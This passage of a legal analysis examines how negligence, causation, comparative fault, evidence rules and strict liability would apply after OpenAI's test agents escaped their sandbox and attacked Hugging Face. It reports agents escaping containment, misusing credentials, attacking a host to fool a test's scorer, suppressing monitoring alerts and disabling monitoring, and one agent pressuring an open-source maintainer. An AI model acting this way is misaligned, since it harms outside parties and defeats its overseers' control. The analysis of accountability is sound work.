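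The claimant could also argue that OpenAI should have run a smaller test. Agents were more likely to join the message board when OpenAI let them reason for longer, and some had far larger allowances than its customers get. OpenAI could have reduced those allowances or removed the 198 tasks that no model had ever solved. OpenAI could fairly reply that the hardest tasks and the largest allowances may show the most about what a new model can do. It could more easily have told the agents that some tasks might be impossible and given them an acceptable way to stop.

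The most convincing version of the argument is that OpenAI should not have resumed the test on 7 July. A court would only have to decide whether getting the results that week instead of a month later was valuable enough to justify resuming. It would not have to condemn safety testing or put a value on it.

### What changes after the first incident

OpenAI called the July attack unprecedented, while Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* quotes Hugging Face's statement that the attack matched a scenario the industry had been forecasting. Both may be accurate, since an event can be foreseeable before it has happened. But jurors are likely to be more forgiving of a company that faced a kind of attack that had never happened before.

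Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, warned in The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* that companies that face similar incidents after OpenAI will not be able to rely on the lack of precedent. He said that showing someone could have anticipated such an incident "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen".

Knowledge of an earlier escape raises the care required because it changes what a sensible developer would believe about the risk. Suppose a precaution costs $500,000 a year and halves the chance of a $100 million loss. It is worth buying only if that chance is above 1%. A developer that reasonably put the chance at 0.5% in early 2026 could omit the precaution, but it could no longer do so if the news from Hugging Face should have raised its estimate to 3%.

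The warning doesn't have to be public. American courts often admit earlier incidents as evidence that a defendant knew of a danger, if they are similar enough to the one in dispute. OpenAI's agents had misused Hugging Face users' accounts in May and taken over the package service in June. The company's staff knew about both incidents, so the July intrusion was not really the first.

Weil's doubts about the isolation claim therefore carry less weight in a second case. Relaxing a model's safeguards for a test may still be reasonable. But a developer can no longer treat an escape through an unknown flaw as a surprise, and a developer that mistakenly leaves a hacking test connected to the internet will have very little defence.

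Plaintiffs could also use OpenAI's announcements against it. If California is right about the two-hour delay on 20 September, the company may have broken its 30-minute rule less than four weeks after announcing it. OpenAI could reply that the alert was not in the most severe category, or that the delay came before anyone was paged.

A second escape would not by itself prove negligence. A developer could still win if it had closed the known escape routes, monitored its agents closely and stopped the escaped agent within minutes, even if that agent had found a new way out and done some damage first.

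### Precautions a claimant could name

| Precaution | Evidence the claimant needs | Likely reply |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnect the package service from the internet | A list of the software the test required; expert evidence that the test would have worked offline | Nobody could predict everything the agents would need |
| Keep some of the product's safeguards on | Test results with and without them | The safeguards would have hidden the model's full abilities |
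| Read the agents' reasoning during hacking tests | The monitor's cost, coverage and error rate before July | Other work seemed riskier, and there would have been too many false alarms |
| Raise an alert on any contact with an outside system | Network records from May to July; the alert settings | The traffic looked like ordinary software downloads |
| Pause the run on 27 June | The responders' notes and the on-call staff's advice | The activity seemed confined to OpenAI's own network |
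| Delay the restart on 7 July | Repair records; what staff knew about the message board | OpenAI had fixed the flaw it knew about |
| Pause automatically after a severe alert | Times of the alert and the stop; proof that software could identify the right run | False alarms would interrupt too many useful tests |
| Warn affected outsiders promptly | The date when staff first saw an outsider's name or credentials in the logs | OpenAI did not know who was affected |
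| Remove tasks that no model had solved | Results of earlier tests; any warning from the test's creators | The hardest tasks were the most informative |

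## Causation, foreseeability and shared fault

A claimant must prove both that the developer was careless and that the carelessness caused the loss. OpenAI conceded only that it could have responded earlier, although The Next Web headlined its report *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. An earlier response would have prevented the breach only if it had come in time and had stopped the agents.

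### Tying the loss to a precaution

California jurors decide whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in causing the harm. In most cases this is the same as the but-for test, under which conduct is not a cause if the same harm would have happened without it. The notes to the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 430. Causation* (2025), a standard jury instruction, explain that "conduct" means the culpable act or omission, not any earlier event. Without OpenAI's test, no agents would have escaped, but that helps a claimant only if running the test was itself careless. Otherwise, the claimant has to name a precaution that OpenAI carelessly omitted and show that it would probably have prevented the loss.

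Causation depends on which precaution the claimant says OpenAI should have taken. OpenAI's decision on 27 June to let the run continue looks bad, but it may not have caused the July intrusion. That run was over by 5 July, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped after testing resumed on 7 July. If OpenAI had paused on 27 June, fixed the flaw it knew about and restarted a week later, the intrusion could still have happened. The claimant would have to argue that an earlier pause would have given staff time to understand the message board and redesign the test.

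The decision to restart is much easier to connect to the loss, because no agents would otherwise have been running these tests when the attack began. OpenAI could reply that a later restart would only have postponed the attack. That reply fails if a careful developer would have used the extra time to disconnect the package service from the internet.

A claim about monitoring needs an additional step, because an alert prevents harm only if someone acts on it. OpenAI's technical report states that the guardrails on its products would have detected the incident as unsafe. OpenAI could reply that staff would have let the run continue anyway, as they did in June, but that argument is risky before a jury and may also fail in law. Britain's House of Lords considered a similar argument in *Bolitho v. City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997). A doctor had failed to attend a sick child, and she said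 that she would not have given him the treatment he needed even if she had come. The judges held that this defence works only if withholding the treatment would itself have been acceptable. The decision does not bind California courts, but its logic is sound, and a developer should not escape liability by arguing that it would have carelessly ignored the alert.

The claimant doesn't have to rule out every other possibility. According to the Judicial Council of California's notes, jurors may rely on ordinary experience to infer that an omission had its expected result. But if the probabilities are evenly balanced, the judge must direct a verdict for the defendant. Claimants also need expert witnesses when causation is too complex for common experience, according to the notes, and an agent's route through a network almost certainly is.

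### When the agent would have found another way out

A developer's best argument on causation is that a persistent agent would have escaped even if the developer had taken reasonable care. OpenAI's agents did find a second route after the company closed the first.

Suppose a careful developer would have disconnected the package service, and the jury accepts that the agents would then have had a 30% chance of finding another exit and causing the same loss. Disconnecting the service would probably have prevented the loss, so the claimant recovers all of it rather than 70% of it. If that chance was 60%, the claimant recovers nothing on this ground.

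A claimant who can prove two careless omissions may do better. Suppose live monitoring would have stopped half of the escapes that got past the stronger barrier. With both precautions, the chance of the loss would have been 30% (60% × 50%), so the claimant wins. Neither precaution would have been enough by itself, because the barrier had only a 40% chance of preventing the loss and monitoring had a 50% chance. The developer also can't argue that the agent would have escaped through another exit that it had carelessly left open, since a careful developer would have closed both.

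The all-or-nothing rule has the odd consequence that the more capable the agent, the harder it is to prove that any particular barrier would have held. A developer could even argue that nothing would have contained its agents. But a developer that believed this before the test had a strong reason to watch the agents continuously or not run the test.

The but-for test has an exception for independent causes that operate at the same time, each sufficient to cause the harm. If agents from two developers wiped the same server in the same minute, each developer could correctly argue that the data would have been lost anyway, and the exception stops both from escaping liability on that ground. The exception doesn't help a claimant when the developer argues that its agent could have escaped by another route that no agent used, because the unused route didn't cause the harm.

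### When faster detection would have prevented only part of the harm

In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), a driver blamed a defect in her car for making her ankle injuries worse in a collision. General Motors had evidence that the collision would have broken her ankles anyway, and the California Supreme Court held that the company was entitled to a jury instruction on that possibility. By the same reasoning, if a careful developer would have shortened an intrusion but not prevented it, a negligent developer should pay only for the additional harm.

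In a hypothetical case, agents enter a hosting company's network and spread to 40 machines before their developer stops them. Rebuilding costs $20,000 per machine and the investigation costs $900,000, a total of $1.7 million. A careful developer would have stopped the agents when they controlled only one machine. The host would then have spent $20,000 on rebuilding and perhaps $500,000 on the investigation, because even a brief intrusion must be investigated. The developer owes the difference, $1.18 million.

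If the host could instead prove that better isolation would have kept the agents out, it would recover the whole $1.7 million, assuming all these costs result from property damage. A claimant may therefore want to prove an isolation failure even when a slow response is easier to prove.

A late warning may cause very little additional harm. If OpenAI had warned Hugging Face on 15 July, two days after the attack ended, the warning could at most have saved the company some days of trying to identify the intruder.

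### The kind of harm and the path it took

Once the claimant has proved factual causation, scope of liability limits the claim to harm resulting from the risks that made the developer's conduct careless. The developer need not have foreseen exactly how the harm would happen. In *Chanda v. Federal Home Loans* (2013), quoted in the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 432. Affirmative Defense* (2025), a California appeal court required only that "the general character of the event or harm" be foreseeable.

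Running hacking agents behind a weak barrier is careless because they may get out and break into someone's computers. If they do, it makes little difference that they escaped through a flaw nobody knew about.

The parties will disagree about how to describe the event. A claimant would say that an agent broke into an outsider's network. The developer would say that hundreds of agents organised themselves on a message board and attacked a hosting company to learn how to fool a test's scorer. Almost any accident is unforeseeable if described in enough detail, so the description should include only details that change the risk a careful developer should have guarded against. The agents' goal doesn't change that risk, because an effective barrier would contain them whatever their goal. Their number and cooperation might change it, if the developer could reasonably have believed that its barrier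 would hold against a single agent.

Harm that a criminal causes later is a harder case. Suppose an agent leaves stolen credentials in an unprotected online account, and a thief finds them and empties a server. The developer could argue that the thief's act was a *superseding cause*, a later event that ends the developer's liability. Under the Judicial Council of California's instruction, the developer would have to prove that the thief acted after the developer's own conduct and in a highly unusual way, that it had no reason to expect such wrongdoing, and that the resulting harm was of a different kind from what could have been expected. It would probably fail, since thieves commonly use exposed credentials. The defence doesn't cover a flaw that a software supplier introduced years before the test, because the supplier's mistake came before the developer's conduct.

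OpenAI could still argue that the Hugging Face intrusion was unprecedented. Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, said in an AFP report carried by The Straits Times that no agent had previously broken out of its sandbox and hacked other people on the internet. He said that deciding a negligence case partly involves asking whether the event was an unavoidable accident that nobody could have foreseen. The argument has some force, because a general warning that agents might one day escape is a weaker basis for foreseeability than evidence that similar agents already do.

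But the general risk was well known. In May 2025, more than a year before the intrusion, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) noted that agents had carried out cyberattacks in tests with some success. It added that models trained by reinforcement learning sometimes reach their goals in unexpected ways, and that some AI had shown rudimentary abilities to evade human oversight. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the state alleges the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an exploitable environment. The state is not suing for negligence, but a negligence claimant could make the same argument. The state's figure of more than 80 losses of control would help that claimant only to the extent that OpenAI knew of such incidents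 before July.

Ryan Calo has warned that later defendants will find it harder to cite the lack of precedent. That would include OpenAI itself if it were sued over an escape after July.

### The agent's autonomy as a defence

Some philosophers think that autonomous machines create a "responsibility gap". Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, traces the term to a 2004 paper by Andreas Matthias, who argued that it is hard to hold manufacturers responsible for a learning machine whose behaviour they can neither predict nor control. Krook writes about criminal law, where a conviction often requires intent. The argument is much weaker in negligence. The owner of an aggressive dog can't predict whom it will bite, but can keep it on a lead, and the dog's unpredictability is a reason to do so.

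California has ruled out the simplest version of this defence. Under section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, added by Assembly Bill 316 (AB 316), a defendant who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not assert "that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm". The section does not require a sale or release, so it covers internal tests, and the word "used" means it also covers outside evaluators.

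AB 316 is a smaller change than it may seem. The Senate Rules Committee's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) reports no case in which a defendant had escaped liability by arguing that an AI acted autonomously. It cites a failed attempt in Canada, where Air Canada refused to honour a discount that its chatbot had promised a passenger. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but a tribunal ordered the airline to pay $812.02. The law firm Baker Botts likewise thinks AB 316 only makes explicit what courts would probably have decided anyway.

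Under AB 316, the claimant must still prove duty, breach and causation. TechNet, a technology industry group, objected that the bill might impose strict liability, but the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replied that the bill would not change the basis for liability. TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce also feared that courts would exclude any evidence about how an AI system behaved. In September 2025, senators added a clause that allows defendants to present other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

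That clause bars a developer from arguing that it isn't responsible because the agent chose to attack Hugging Face, but allows it to argue that no careful developer would have expected the agent to get through the barrier. Judges will have to distinguish closely between the two arguments. Much of the evidence for them would be the same, so defence lawyers will presumably present it as evidence about foreseeability.

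The California statute expressly allows evidence of foreseeability. The California State Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), a staff analysis of the final bill, confusingly states that the bill is meant to prevent defendants from arguing that an AI acted unforeseeably, but a court should follow the enacted text.

### Dividing fault among several parties

Several parties may share the blame for an agent's escape. Until 1975, a California claimant whose carelessness had contributed to an accident recovered nothing. Now, under *comparative fault*, jurors assign each party at fault a percentage of the blame, and the claimant's award falls by the claimant's share. A claimant who was 90% at fault can still recover 10% of its loss.

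Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 405. Comparative Fault of Plaintiff* (2026), the defendant must prove that the victim was negligent and that this negligence was a substantial factor in the harm. OpenAI would point to the weaknesses in Hugging Face's systems and perhaps to a slow weekend response. It would have to show that a reasonable hosting company would have done better, because a company can take reasonable care against ordinary hackers and still fail to stop hundreds of coordinated agents. California's rule against using later repairs to prove negligence is not limited to defendants' repairs, so it should also stop OpenAI from relying on Hugging Face's later improvements to its alerts.

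OpenAI would also struggle to convince a jury both that its agents would have escaped whatever precautions it took and that Hugging Face would have kept them out by fixing one more weakness.

A software supplier is not negligent merely because its product had a flaw, and a developer that wants the jury to assign the supplier a share of responsibility must prove that the supplier deserves it. A known flaw may instead increase the developer's own share. Axios reports that on 19 July OpenAI's agents identified a recently disclosed vulnerability in a Linux machine underlying their test environment. Once a supplier has disclosed a flaw and issued a fix, blame tends to shift to any customer that had time to install the fix but did not. If a court treats the software as a product, the supplier may be liable without negligence, but jurors can still divide responsibility between the supplier and a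 negligent developer under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1207B. Strict Liability—Comparative Fault of Third Person*.

The agent itself should not be assigned a percentage of the fault, because section 1714.46 allows evidence about the fault of another "person or entity" and the law treats the agent as property.

A defendant may have to pay more than its percentage share of the damages. Under section 1431.2 of the California Civil Code, each defendant pays only its own share of non-economic damages, such as those for pain or injury to reputation. But defendants remain *jointly liable* for economic damages, which include repairs, loss of use and lost business. The victim can therefore collect all the economic damages from any one defendant, minus the victim's own share of the fault.

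In *DaFonte v. Up-Right, Inc.* (Supreme Court of California, 1992), a 15-year-old farm worker injured his arm while cleaning a grape harvester. The jury put 15% of the fault on him, 45% on his employer and 40% on the manufacturer, and found $355,000 in economic damages and $300,000 in non-economic damages. Before any adjustment for workers' compensation, the manufacturer owed both its own and the employer's shares of the economic damages (85%, or $301,750), but only its own share of the non-economic damages (40%, or $120,000). The losses from a computer intrusion are almost all economic, so a developer that was only partly at fault could have to pay nearly all the damages.

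### A misconfigured test run by a contractor

Suppose a developer hires an outside evaluator to run a hacking test and gives it a model with some safeguards removed. The evaluator selects the "offline" setting in a supplier's sandbox software. A careless error in the software leaves the internet connection open, and neither the evaluator nor the developer checks the connection. The agent then uses a leaked password to break into an account at a hosting company, which knew about the leak but had not changed the password. The agent damages servers, and the host loses $1 million in repair costs and lost business.

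The developer would blame the evaluator. Gabison and Xian (2025) explain in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* that a company is not automatically liable for a contractor's wrongs, although courts consider both the contract and how much control the company exercised. The host therefore needs to show that the developer itself was careless, for example by choosing an unqualified evaluator or handing over the model without asking for proof that the environment was offline. If a simple connection test would have revealed the problem, the host can also prove causation. The evaluator's mistake would not be a superseding cause, because failing to check a setting is not extraordinary.

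Suppose the jury assigns 40% of the fault to the evaluator, 30% to the developer, 20% to the host and 10% to the software supplier. The host can recover $800,000 and collect all of it from the developer. The developer can then claim $400,000 from the evaluator and $100,000 from the supplier. If the evaluator is insolvent, the developer and the supplier split the evaluator's $400,000 three to one, in proportion to their own shares of the fault.

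| Party | Share of fault | Final cost if everyone can pay | Final cost if the evaluator is insolvent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | 40% | $400,000 | $0 |
| Developer | 30% | $300,000 | $600,000 |
| Host (the victim) | 20% | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Software supplier | 10% | $100,000 | $200,000 |

Whether the developer was at fault matters much more to the host than the developer's exact percentage of fault. A developer with only a 5% share could still have to pay the host's entire award. If the developer's share were zero, the host could collect only from the evaluator and the supplier, which may be small companies with little insurance.

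The developer can protect itself by hiring an insured evaluator and contractually requiring it to cover any losses it causes. The contract can change which company ultimately pays, but it can't reduce what the host may collect, because the host never agreed to it.

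## Proving fault when the developer holds the evidence

After the July intrusion, Hugging Face could see what the agents had done on its own servers, but not what OpenAI's staff had known or decided. A negligence claimant has to prove both. The claimant must offer enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find a breach (the *burden of production*) and then convince the jury that a breach is more likely than not (the *burden of persuasion*). If the claimant doesn't meet the burden of production, the judge ends the case without letting the jury decide it.

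Weil points out that Hugging Face would avoid several obstacles that plaintiffs often face, because OpenAI identified itself, published its decision to weaken the models' safeguards, and can afford to pay. He still thinks fault would be hard to prove, partly because OpenAI holds the relevant evidence. A victim whose attacker never came forward would be much worse off.

### The records a claimant needs

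Run logs, which record the agents' commands and written reasoning, would show how and when the agents got out. Network settings would show which routes to the internet were open. The claimant needs the settings from the time the agents got out, because OpenAI later rebuilt the package service and then removed it. Alert histories would show who saw each warning and when.

Internal warnings and risk decisions are probably more useful to the claimant than any of these, because they show what people at the company knew. The claimant would want the messages about the decisions to run the test with few safeguards and to approve the restart on 7 July, including any objections from colleagues.

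The outside investigation doesn't fill this gap. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, which leaves out the June decision to let the run continue. In later cases the logs may also be incomplete. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the state's complaint discusses OpenAI's disclosure in October that it had found agents in internal use could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

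Governments can demand documents before they sue, while a private claimant generally has to file a suit first. California served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The Attorney General alleges in the complaint that OpenAI has so far supplied only some public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office.

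### Pleading and discovery

The complaint that begins a suit must allege facts, not just assert that the defendant was careless. Federal courts have required those facts to make the claim plausible since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) and *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009). California's state courts are more lenient, especially about facts that the defendant knows better than the claimant. Hugging Face could take the facts for its complaint from OpenAI's own reports. A victim of an undisclosed escape might know only the internet address from which the attack came. It could sue an unnamed "Doe" defendant and ask the court to order the cloud provider that hosts the address to identify its customer.

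If the court doesn't dismiss the complaint, the case moves to *discovery*, in which each side must hand over relevant documents, answer written questions and let its employees testify under oath. The claimant can also demand records from other companies, such as Modal. Judges limit requests that are too broad. A demand for the logs of every test OpenAI has run would probably fail, but a demand for the package service's logs and alerts from April to July should succeed. In California, if a party deliberately destroys or conceals evidence, jurors may infer that the evidence would have hurt its case.

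A developer will object that its logs and test designs contain trade secrets. Judges usually respond with a protective order, which might let only the claimant's lawyers and experts read the documents. The claimant may also have to show that it needs the secret. In *Bridgestone/Firestone v. Superior Court* (1992), people suing over a tyre failure asked for the company's rubber formulas, and a California appeal court refused because they had not shown they needed the formulas to prove their case. Someone suing over an escaped agent would have a similar problem if they asked for the model's weights or training methods, but could easily explain why they need the alert history.

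In Apple's trade secrets suit against OpenAI, a judge gave Apple access to employees' testimony and selected OpenAI documents, according to AppleInsider's *Apple will get access to select OpenAI documents, judge rules* (2026).

### Privilege over incident investigations

Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers, and work-product protection covers material prepared for litigation. Neither protects the underlying facts. The developer's logs existed before any lawyer became involved, so the developer has to produce them even if it can withhold its lawyers' analysis.

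Whether the claimant can get an outside investigator's report is a harder question. Courts have faced it in data-breach cases, most notably after a 2019 breach at the bank Capital One exposed the data of 106 million applicants. The bank's law firm hired Mandiant, a cybersecurity company, to write a report on the causes. According to LexBlog, the work was nearly identical to what Mandiant had agreed to do for the bank in 2015, and the report later went to many employees, the board, four federal regulators and the bank's auditor.

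A federal magistrate judge in Virginia ordered Capital One to give Mandiant's report to the people suing the bank. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Capital One Court Rejects Work Product Protection* explains that the bank had not shown that Mandiant would have written a substantially different report without the prospect of litigation. A district judge upheld the order on 25 June 2020, according to National Law Review's *District Court Decides Capital One Forensic Report Dispute*.

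Other courts protect investigation reports more readily. Hogan Lovells' *Cyber investigations and privilege* contrasts the Capital One order with a 2017 ruling by a federal court in California over a breach at the credit bureau Experian. Under the California court's more flexible approach, a report can stay protected if preparing for litigation was a key reason for writing it, even if there were others. Whether a victim can obtain the report may therefore depend on where they sue.

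OpenAI's investigation had an obvious public purpose. OpenAI (2026) wrote on 29 July that, since the early days of the response, the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike had been helping it check its understanding of what the models did, and that the work of METR and Redwood would inform OpenAI's own technical report. A claimant could argue that CrowdStrike's findings are not privileged because OpenAI would have needed them even if no one sued, to repair its network and explain the incident. OpenAI would have a much better claim to privilege over a separate analysis by its lawyers of whether staff had been careless.

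Faegre Drinker's *Disclosure Ordered of Data Breach Incident Response Report Prepared for Outside Counsel* objects that the Capital One order arguably discourages companies from working with forensic firms before an incident. That would hurt AI developers, since an investigator who already knows the network can respond faster. But a developer can still work with a forensic firm in advance and commission any legal analysis under a separate contract.

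### Expert witnesses

Ramakrishnan warns that claimants may have plenty of evidence and still struggle to find an expert to explain it. Many of the leading independent organisations that test models were founded by former employees of the developers, and he thinks many such experts still hold shares in those companies. The organisations also depend on the developers' voluntary cooperation for access to models, which gives them a reason not to testify against the developers.

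This should be less of a problem for claims about containment than for claims about how a model behaves. A network-security engineer with no ties to the AI industry could explain why a hacking test should not have had a route to the internet, or how quickly staff should respond to an alert.

The claimant needs an AI specialist to answer the argument that the agents would have found another way out. The best evidence might come from running OpenAI's research model again behind a stronger barrier. OpenAI has stopped using that model and would object, with some justification, that the experiment was dangerous. Without the experiment, both sides' experts would have to estimate the chance of another escape. California judges can exclude speculative expert testimony under *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012), so an expert who put that chance at 30% would have to show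 where the number came from.

### Res ipsa loquitur

Sometimes an accident is itself evidence of carelessness. In *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a man in the street. The English judges held that the man did not have to explain how it fell, because barrels rarely fall out of windows unless someone has been careless. Lawyers call this principle *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself".

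California courts apply the doctrine of res ipsa loquitur if the accident is of a kind that ordinarily happens only through someone's negligence, something in the defendant's exclusive control caused the accident, and the claimant's voluntary conduct did not. If a claimant proves all this, the defendant has to produce evidence that it was careful. Once the defendant does, the jury weighs all the evidence, and the burden of persuasion stays with the claimant.

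Whether an escape ordinarily implies negligence is the hardest of these conditions to judge. In *Brown v. Poway Unified School District* (1993), a man slipped on a slice of lunch meat in a school corridor, and the California Supreme Court refused to apply the principle because such falls often happen without anyone's negligence. There is no comparable experience with escaped agents to show how often negligence is the cause.

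Suppose developers run 1,000 hacking tests, 200 of them carelessly. Agents escape from 5% of the careless tests and 0.5% of the careful ones, which makes 10 careless escapes and 4 careful ones. About 71% of escapes involve carelessness, so an escape is good evidence of it. Now suppose more capable agents escape from 10% of the careless tests and 4% of the careful ones. That makes 20 careless escapes and 32 careful ones, so only about 38% of escapes involve carelessness. An escape therefore becomes weaker evidence of carelessness as agents get better at escaping from careful developers.

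The strength of the evidence also depends on the type of escape. If a developer intended a test to be offline but left it connected to the internet, as Anthropic did, the most likely explanation is a careless mistake. An escape through a previously unknown software flaw is much weaker evidence of carelessness. Hugging Face could instead describe the accident as hundreds of agents using the internet for three days without their developer noticing, which suggests carelessness more strongly than the escape alone.

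Courts can find that a developer had exclusive control even when the complaint is that it lost control of its agent, because they can look at an earlier moment. In *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co.* (1944), a bottle exploded in a waitress's hand after it had left the company's possession. The California Supreme Court let her rely on res ipsa because the company had controlled the bottle when the alleged negligence occurred, and she had shown that nobody had damaged it since. A developer similarly controls an internal test until the agent gets out. Exclusive control is harder to show if an outside evaluator ran the test.

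OpenAI would argue that weaknesses in Hugging Face's systems contributed to the intrusion. That should not defeat the inference, because those weaknesses had nothing to do with how the agents got out of OpenAI's network, and the jury can account for them by reducing the damages.

### The malfunction doctrine

To make this kind of inference more predictable, Ramakrishnan proposes that a claimant who proves that a model clearly malfunctioned should reach the jury without expert testimony or other evidence of breach. He expects that people injured by egregious model behaviour will usually be able to find evidence of carelessness, but finding it costs money and the result is uncertain. This lowers the settlements they can expect and may deter some from suing. Many states already have a similar rule in product liability, where an obvious malfunction can count as evidence of a defect.

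He suggests two ways to define a malfunction. Under the first, a model malfunctions if it behaves much as a human agent would and does something that would be seriously unlawful and injurious if a human did it, such as a crime or an intentional tort. Under the second, it malfunctions if it violates a clear safety expectation of its users or third parties. An agent that breaks into a stranger's servers with stolen passwords meets both definitions. Because the doctrine belongs to negligence law, it also covers internal tests.

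In the milder version of the proposal, the jury may infer a breach from the malfunction, but the claimant still has the burden of persuasion. In the stronger version, the developer must prove that it took reasonable care. The table compares the two versions for a claimant who proves the malfunction but offers no other evidence of breach.

| Rule | If the developer offers no evidence of care | If the jury finds the evidence evenly balanced |
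|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence, without res ipsa | The judge ends the case | The developer wins |
| Malfunction permits an inference | The jury may find a breach but need not | The developer wins |
| California's res ipsa rule, if its conditions are met | The jury must find a breach | The developer wins |
| Malfunction shifts the burden of persuasion | The jury must find a breach | The claimant wins |

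The main objection is that agents also escape from careful developers. Weil concludes from the Hugging Face incident that a substantial risk can remain despite reasonable care. If so, jurors who see a wrecked server and an agent that appears to have acted criminally may find a breach whatever precautions the developer took, and negligence would move closer to strict liability. Ramakrishnan accepts that his doctrine would move negligence somewhat in that direction.

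He replies that an egregious malfunction is strong evidence of fault, because the developer either failed to detect a serious risk or went ahead despite knowing about it. He adds that the developer can still win by showing that it took care, which gives it a reason to take precautions that it would not have under strict liability. He also doubts that claimants would stop investigating what the developer did wrong, because evidence of serious wrongdoing can increase their damages.

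His reply works better for a released chatbot than for a hacking test. A chatbot that encourages suicide should never have reached the user in that state. In a hacking test, the developer deliberately runs an agent that may attack things, and can have good reasons to do so. The agent's crime is therefore weak evidence that the developer was careless, and a failure of the barrier or the monitoring is stronger evidence. A court that adopted the doctrine for internal tests should base the inference on the loss of containment. The milder version of the doctrine seems sufficient in most cases.

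The case for shifting the burden is stronger when the developer's carelessness has left the claimant without evidence. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and his young son drowned in a motel pool that had no lifeguard, and nobody saw how it happened. A lifeguard would have been a witness as well as a rescuer, so the California Supreme Court required the owners to prove that the lack of a lifeguard had not caused the deaths. *Haft* concerned causation rather than fault, but a developer that kept no usable logs of a dangerous test has deprived the claimant of evidence in much the same way.

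### Later safety measures and public reports

Section 1151 of California's Evidence Code bars a claimant from proving negligence with precautions that the defendant took after the event. The rule encourages repairs, and it also makes sense because a later precaution may show only that the company learned from the accident.

The rule has exceptions. A claimant may still use a later measure to rebut a defendant's assertion that the precaution was impossible. Federal courts also allow this use if the defendant denies controlling whatever caused the harm. If a developer denied controlling an evaluator's test environment, the claimant could show that the developer reconfigured that environment the next day. The California Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that section 1151 does not apply to strict product liability claims.

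An incident report is not itself a precaution, and federal appeals courts have mostly held that the equivalent federal rule doesn't cover investigations after an accident, although a judge may remove the parts that describe repairs. The rule against hearsay, which generally excludes statements made outside court, doesn't prevent a claimant from using a company's own statements against it. Hugging Face could therefore show a jury much of what OpenAI has published. OpenAI did not write the METR and Redwood report, so Hugging Face would probably need one of the report's authors to testify.

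A judge might have to decide almost page by page which parts of OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* a jury could see. The jury could see the account of the alerts in June and July, because it describes what happened before the intrusion. It could probably also see the finding that OpenAI's product guardrails would have detected the incident, because those guardrails already existed. The judge would probably exclude the plan to strengthen the research network, because it describes later precautions. OpenAI's estimate that its new monitoring would have given more than a day's warning is harder to classify, because it is part of an investigation but concerns a system that OpenAI installed afterwards.

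The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes OpenAI as calling the attack a "warning shot" and evidence of what agents can do "without proper safeguards". A claimant would present the phrase "without proper safeguards" as an admission, and OpenAI would reply that it describes a general risk. OpenAI also promised "more isolated" test environments, but the claimant could not use them to prove that the old ones were inadequate.

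Section 1151 covers only precautions taken after the event in dispute. OpenAI repaired the package service and removed the shared credential from new runs before the intrusion of 11 July, so Hugging Face could use both measures to show what OpenAI already knew. Likewise, someone harmed by an escape in late September could use every precaution that OpenAI adopted in August.

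## Strict, product and vicarious liability compared with negligence

American law imposes strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, product liability for defective goods, and vicarious liability for the wrongs of employees. Any of these could spare the victim of an escaped agent some of the difficulty of proving that the developer was careless, but courts would have to stretch them to cover a developer's internal use of its agents.

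### Abnormally dangerous activities

California courts use the term "ultrahazardous" for abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting, and testing a product can qualify. In *Smith v. Lockheed Propulsion* (1967), a state appeal court applied strict liability to a company whose test firing of a rocket motor had allegedly damaged neighbours' property.

Section 520 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts tells judges to consider six factors:

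1. whether the activity creates a high degree of risk to people or property
2. whether any harm is likely to be great
3. whether reasonable care could eliminate the risk
4. how common the activity is
5. whether the activity suits the place where it happens
6. whether its dangers outweigh its value to the community

A commentary published by Mondaq argues that the escapes of 2026 satisfy all six. Its most useful evidence, on the third, comes from tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which agents took 19 unauthorised actions across 122 sessions. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented online personas to pressure its maintainer. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access, so no barrier had failed, but this also means the tests can't show that disconnecting the agents would have left outsiders at risk.

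The fifth factor makes sense for blasting, which may be safe in a desert but reckless in a city. The nearest equivalent to location for a hacking agent is its network connection, so running one on an offline machine is comparable to blasting in a desert.

Section 20 of the Restatement (Third) has a shorter test. An activity is abnormally dangerous if it is not in common usage and creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved, including potential victims, takes reasonable care. A developer could therefore argue that its agents pose little risk to companies with good security.

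In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), Judge Richard Posner reasoned that negligence law is enough when reasonable care would prevent an accident. A toxic, flammable chemical had leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago, and the clean-up cost the railway almost $1 million. Posner refused to hold the chemical's shipper strictly liable, because the leak seemed to result from carelessness rather than from a property of the chemical that careful people couldn't control.

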